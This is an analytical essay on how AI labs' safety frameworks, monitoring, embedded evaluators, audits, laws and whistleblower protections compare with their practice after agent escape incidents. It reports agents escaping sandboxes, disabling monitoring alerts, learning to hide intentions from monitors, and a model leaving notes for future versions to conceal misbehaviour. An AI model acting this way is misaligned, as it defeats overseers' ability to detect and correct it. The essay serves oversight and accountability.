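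A report has little lasting effect if the lab fixes only the specific weakness it describes, as OpenAI did on July 5. Thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that catching escape attempts as models get better at them is not a medium- or long-term solution. He thinks learning from early use can work if the lab finds the underlying problem, but that repeated patches only postpone a worse failure.

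This objection is convincing for models that OpenAI has trained to persist and rewarded for exploits. Each incident investigation should therefore cover why the model was looking for a way out, as well as how it got out. OpenAI's guidelines also make the useful recommendation that labs be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence.

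The lab then has to change the written rule. In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", in a passage that thezvi quotes. In separate posts since then, it has announced response deadlines, safety cases and training without internet access. In September, it said it was working on a framework to codify its training practices.

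For now, OpenAI's practice is in some ways stricter than its main safety framework. This is safer than the opposite, but OpenAI could quietly drop a practice that isn't in the framework, and outsiders would find it hard to call that a breach. The most useful addition to the framework would be a condition for restarting work after an escape.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's versions

Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's list of jobs is its "eyes on everything" goal, which emphasises records more than permission. Logs of what both staff and models do could, in principle, reveal more than Control Room, because staff can undermine a safeguard without running a model.

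Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a rule, similar to OpenAI's safety cases, that required a full case about the risk from misaligned models. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), high-risk cases would go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic now relies on Risk Reports, but reports issued every few months can't be used to approve each training run. OpenAI's safety cases cover individual jobs, so they are better suited to catching recent changes.

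Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert" differently, to mean that a model's test results are approaching a dangerous level of ability. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review a plan for responding. This process suits a risk that develops over months, but it is too slow when an agent has just left its sandbox and a response is needed within minutes.

InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy of offline training in October.

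### Signs that rules and practice are separating

Five indicators would help a lab's board notice a growing gap between its rules and its research before an incident reveals it. The three labs disclose parts of some of these indicators, but none appears to publish all five regularly.

| Indicator | Warning sign | What labs disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent work with an identifier, a current safety case and a working monitor | The share falls, or a whole kind of work is missing | OpenAI names the kinds of work it monitors, but not their share of its total computing |
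| Age of the latest test relative to the model in use | The model has had more training or gained new tools since the test | OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results and periodic reviews, mainly for released models |
| Exceptions granted | Exceptions increase, or staff keep renewing the same one | Anthropic promises to track and report noteworthy departures from its Risk Reports |
| Unanswered alerts | Responses slow down, or more alerts pass the deadline | OpenAI gave response times for one incident in September |
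| Results of planted test incidents | The monitor misses more, or staff take longer to stop the job | OpenAI and Anthropic have described some replays of real incidents |

Counting agents or computing power would measure the lab's monitoring coverage more accurately than counting jobs. If the lab monitors 990 of its 1,000 jobs, it can report 99% coverage, even though the other ten might include a test with tens of thousands of agents, as in July.

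A test's age in days is also a poor guide to whether its results still apply. Three-month-old results may still hold if the model hasn't changed, while six weeks of reinforcement learning can make newer ones useless. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under European rules, OpenAI reviews its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new connection increases the risk. A lab that applied this second requirement to every internal checkpoint would catch outdated scores that scheduled reviews miss.

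A count of unanswered alerts would not have shown a problem at OpenAI on June 27, because staff answered the alert. The lab should also count how often responders confirm a violation but let the job continue, and record their reasons. A few such decisions may be sensible, but a steady rise would suggest that people are getting used to something the rules forbid.

A planted incident is a fake escape or theft that the lab stages without telling the responders. It tests everything from the monitor to the person who stops the job, whereas a replay mostly tests the software. The lab needs many planted incidents to estimate a catch rate. If a monitor catches nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 82–95%.

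The planted incidents also have to be difficult. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's monitoring, one commenter objected that although the monitor had flagged everything employees reported, this was too easy a test, and wanted it tested against attacks designed to evade it. A reply argued that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that its reasoning would probably reveal the plan, since the models seemed unable to control what they wrote there. That argument is weaker now that Astra can follow arbitrary rules in its reasoning much more often than Sol.

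### When the monitor becomes the problem

A model can mislead its monitor, as Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled Anthropic's. Agents can also disable a monitor. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts from a monitoring system. A lab should therefore keep monitors on systems that agents have no permission to change, and treat it as a fault when a monitor stops sending signals. OpenAI could use Control Room to refuse to run a job when this happens to its monitor.

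A lab can weaken its monitoring by penalising a model when a monitor catches it planning to cheat, though this is the natural response. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models' "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intentions. The lab would see fewer alerts and might conclude that the model had improved, when it had mainly become harder to catch. OpenAI therefore advises labs not to show a model's reasoning to the automated graders that reward it.

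It is hard to keep monitoring completely separate from training. OpenAI tracks its monitors' flags throughout training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is sensible, but if researchers keep changing the training until the flags disappear, they may select a model that avoids detection, even if no grader ever saw its reasoning. A lab could reduce this risk by keeping one monitor out of all training decisions and using it only to check the finished model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator working with OpenAI, plans to assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable.

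On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits for the industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building stronger models.

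The proposal would fix a weakness in thresholds based only on dangerous abilities. A new model might be no better at hacking than its predecessor but much harder to monitor, so safeguards that contained the old model might fail on the new one. The proposal would treat that difficulty in monitoring as a reason to wait. To work, it needs an agreed minimum for monitoring, such as the share of difficult planted incidents that must be caught, and someone to decide whether a lab has met it. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

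## Who outside the lab can check it, and what can they do?

Four groups can check whether a lab follows its own rules: evaluators who work inside it for a few months, auditors, governments and courts, and employees who report what they see. Evaluators and employees can see the most, but they have no power over the lab. Governments and courts can order a lab to change, but they usually act after something has gone wrong, and they rely heavily on what the lab or its staff tell them.

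| | What they can see | Who appoints and pays them | May they publish? | Can they stop a dangerous run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Selected models, records and staff | The lab chooses them; some take no payment | Often, after redactions | No |
| Auditors | The records that the audit covers | Usually the company | Depends on the law or contract | No |
| Regulators and courts | Whatever they can legally demand | The public | Usually | Yes, but rarely in time |
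| Employees | Daily work and internal discussions | The lab | The law mainly protects reports to authorities | Only if their job includes that power |

### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its models, data and staff. Before 2026, labs mostly brought in outsiders shortly before a launch. Since GPT-4, for example, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release.

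An evaluator who sees only a nearly finished model can't easily tell why it behaves well. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. A model that doesn't resist being shut down in a test may behave that way because its developer trained it for that test, and an evaluator needs the training data to find out.

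OpenAI tried a small version of embedded assessment from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and also found several new flaws, according to METR. So one or two people can find real problems within weeks if they can examine the system itself.

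On September 12, after Amodei proposed putting evaluators in every leading lab, Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

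Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level, where evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio does and won't need approval to publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

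| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Relevant code and training data, checkpoints, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
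| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run; the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is unsettled |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Selected models, tests, results and safety cases | Six weeks; no public results about models that only staff use |

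Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI had a specific reason to ask for this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

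These are useful questions, and the four organisations are credible choices. METR can decide for itself what to look for within the run it studies. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to begin a longer assessment in early 2027. It would cover how test results affect release decisions, which bears much more directly on whether OpenAI's rules govern its work.

But the assessors have much less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI approves, though it can suggest others. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the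 industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment.

Thezvi also objects that none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That matters because an assessor confined to one training run could have missed the July attack, which took place in a hacking test. To understand why the test continued after June 27, an assessor would have needed to talk to the on-call staff or read their messages to each other.

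The limits soon led to a public dispute. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was withholding promised access by limiting the whole assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with its transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right.

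The scope matters whoever is right, because studying one stage of one model's training can't show that models never attempted subversion in internal use. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. If Apollo does, and explains which missing access prevented a conclusion, the public will still learn something about OpenAI.

### What assessors may publish

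Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

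Anthropic's final terms with METR are fairly strong. Anthropic can't veto findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, by contrast, the company received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

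Apollo's terms are stronger than the pilot's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something, such as that a monitor was off for two days, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

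This protects OpenAI from careless rumours, but it makes access to records more important. Apollo could check the engineer's story if it had complete logs, but if it had only selected logs, it might have to leave the most important fact out of its report.

### Audits required by law or by promise

An auditor checks a company against a set standard, usually on a regular schedule. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California has turned to a registry of auditors. A registry can help people find qualified auditors, but it doesn't make an auditor independent if the company still picks and pays them.

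An annual audit can show whether the lab kept its testing schedule throughout the year, how often it granted exceptions and whether staff stopped jobs when the rules required it. It is too infrequent to determine whether last week's checkpoint is dangerous.

An audit's standard matters even more than its schedule. A lab could run every required test on an outdated model, and the auditor would catch this only by comparing a sample of test reports with the models in use.

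OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in late September. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. But The Indian Express reports that it doesn't specify how evaluators should work, and TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* notes that it has no enforcement mechanism. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a much narrower review than the one Altman promised.

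### How a lab's own policy becomes law

California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The Midas Project has alleged that OpenAI violated the law by breaking its framework, which OpenAI denies. The group's Tyler Johnston told Forlini that it is "totally up to" developers to choose the rules.

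This gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab promises to test its strongest model every month but misses August, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and tests twice a year. The first lab has broken its framework even though it tested 11 times, and the second probably hasn't. A company can also keep its demanding promises in a voluntary document and put only general ones in the legal framework.

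SB 53 reduces the incentive to write a vague framework but doesn't remove it. A large developer's framework must address a list of subjects, including its thresholds and its use of outside assessors, and the developer must publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes a material change. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a developer can cover every subject honestly and still promise very little. A legal minimum for testing and monitoring would fix this, because a company could no longer reduce its duties by writing a vaguer framework.

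The penalty is also small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI's search of its old records costs more than $500,000 a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would cover about two days of that search. The total would be larger if a court counted each model or each missed test as a separate violation. For now, bad publicity and the cost of litigation probably deter the labs more than the penalty does.

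### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta filed California's lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, the day the company announced its assessors. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public, and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Reports on the complaint by CBS News, the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*) and the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) mention no claim under SB 53.

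Much of the case is about monitoring. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but failed to monitor those tests adequately and ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

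In his suit against OpenAI, Attorney General Bonta asks a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls unlawful. OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out, and pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation it allowed, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognising misaligned behaviour. It also said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, in September, and says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

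The choice of legal claims makes sense. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI had broken a specific duty in the law or in its own legal framework. A nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so having promised little is no defense. The deception claim can also cover statements in blog posts and interviews that never appeared in a framework.

Each approach has a drawback. If companies learn that a reassuring blog post can become evidence against them, they may publish less about their safeguards. A nuisance claim requires a judge to decide what counts as adequate monitoring in an industry with no agreed standard. OpenAI can argue that its practices in July were normal for the time, since Anthropic and Google also discovered break-ins months late. Bonta can answer that OpenAI already had monitors that it didn't use on its riskiest tests.

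The court is also slow compared with the danger. Bonta sued about four months after the July attack, and he still has to prove his allegations. But the suit could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages and require staff to testify, which could explain why on-call staff let the test continue in June.

### Europe's powers and their limits

The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

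These powers mostly concern models on the market, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on sale or into service. The Commission would therefore have had much less power over the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack than over GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to assess risks during development too, but the Commission's power to withdraw products doesn't cover a model that was never for sale.

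TVN24 reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in the autumn that the AI Act was sufficient to manage the risk from uncontrolled AI systems. Her claim is easier to defend for released models than for research. The Commission's enforcement powers are only months old, so they are largely untested in a crisis.

Even skilled government testers may also have no right to see a model. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies to provide their models. The Trump administration had also blocked its early access to American models, but lifted the restriction this autumn.

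Researchers from 34 countries, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a new body to set common safeguards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign. He argues that the recent incidents came mainly from engineering errors. If he is right, the case for inspection may be stronger, since inspectors are good at finding errors such as a shared credential or an open network connection.

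### What only employees can report

Employees can report problems that an assessor wouldn't know to ask about. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, says they had raised concerns inside the company about possible new model architectures that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control. Architecture is one of the few subjects that Anthropic keeps from METR. If a company's new design would make its monitors useless, its employees may be the only people who can warn about it.

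OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the investigation found more than the researchers' public letter described, and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with the decision. The company suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages with that person to disappear.

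The researchers dispute this. Balesni said he never shared the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

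The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. Disappearing messages are a reasonable cause for concern at a company that guards valuable secrets, but they don't show what anyone disclosed. Staff now know that OpenAI fired colleagues over contact with outside evaluators, but not exactly where the limit was. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, cautious employees will probably tell assessors less. That weakens embedded assessment, whose advantage over outside testing is that assessors can talk to staff. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell assessors.

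SB 53 would not necessarily have protected these conversations. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list METR or newspapers as recipients. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

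An employee on the OpenAI team that saw agents reach the internet in May might have found it hard to argue, without knowing about the later attack, that one escape threatened 50 lives. The second ground would also be uncertain if the company had broken no clear promise in its legal framework. A vague framework can therefore weaken the protection for employees as well as the duties of the company. Other California laws protect staff who report suspected breaches of the law to the government, but these don't help much if no law covers the danger.

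SB 53 also requires a large developer to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform its directors at least quarterly. Two OpenAI employees told the *New York Times* that they had sent executives a warning before the attack. If directors learned of a warning like that through the channel, they could ask why the company had done nothing about it.

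The EU's whistleblower rules, which now cover breaches of the AI Act, go further in that they can protect a person who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to contact it. An employee who wants legal protection is safer contacting that office than an evaluator, even if the evaluator would understand the information better.

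### The case against wider access

When a lab lets more people see its models and safeguards, more people could leak them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with detailed notes on several labs' weaknesses would be an attractive target.

This is a good reason to control how assessors work, but a weaker reason to hide what they find. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the company's devices never left the premises. OpenAI also had good reason to keep the full 61-page report private, because a description of how to evade its monitor could help an attacker. But the assessors could safely retest each flaw and publish how many OpenAI had fixed.

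Making assessors independent of the company's goodwill is harder. METR takes no payment for assessing risk, but it accepts free access and computing credits from the companies. METR and Redwood Research acknowledge that while writing their report on the Hugging Face attack, they worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. This worry influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

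Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't replace them if it dislikes their conclusions. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A public body could appoint assessors, pay them from a common fund, and guarantee their access for a fixed term. The assessors would have less reason to worry about the company's reaction, and the company would find it harder to choose the most sympathetic evaluator.

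There are also very few people who can do this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time trying to keep up with internal documents. Apollo's six people will do a total of 24 person-months of work, which isn't much at a company whose own review after the July attack covered millions of runs.

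To protect trade secrets, the labs have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would worsen the shortage of experienced evaluators, because METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations have comparable experience. AI models can help evaluators read more, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the July investigation, but then the evaluators have to check whether the model is misleading them.

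Krell's objection is a good reason not to treat a short assessment as a certificate of safety. But six people can still learn a lot from a well-chosen sample, so it is a weaker reason to skip the assessment. The assessors would need to draw that sample themselves from a complete list of the lab's jobs, including tests and jobs involving unreleased research models. If the lab chooses which run they examine, even a careful assessment can't show whether the lab follows its rules in its other runs.
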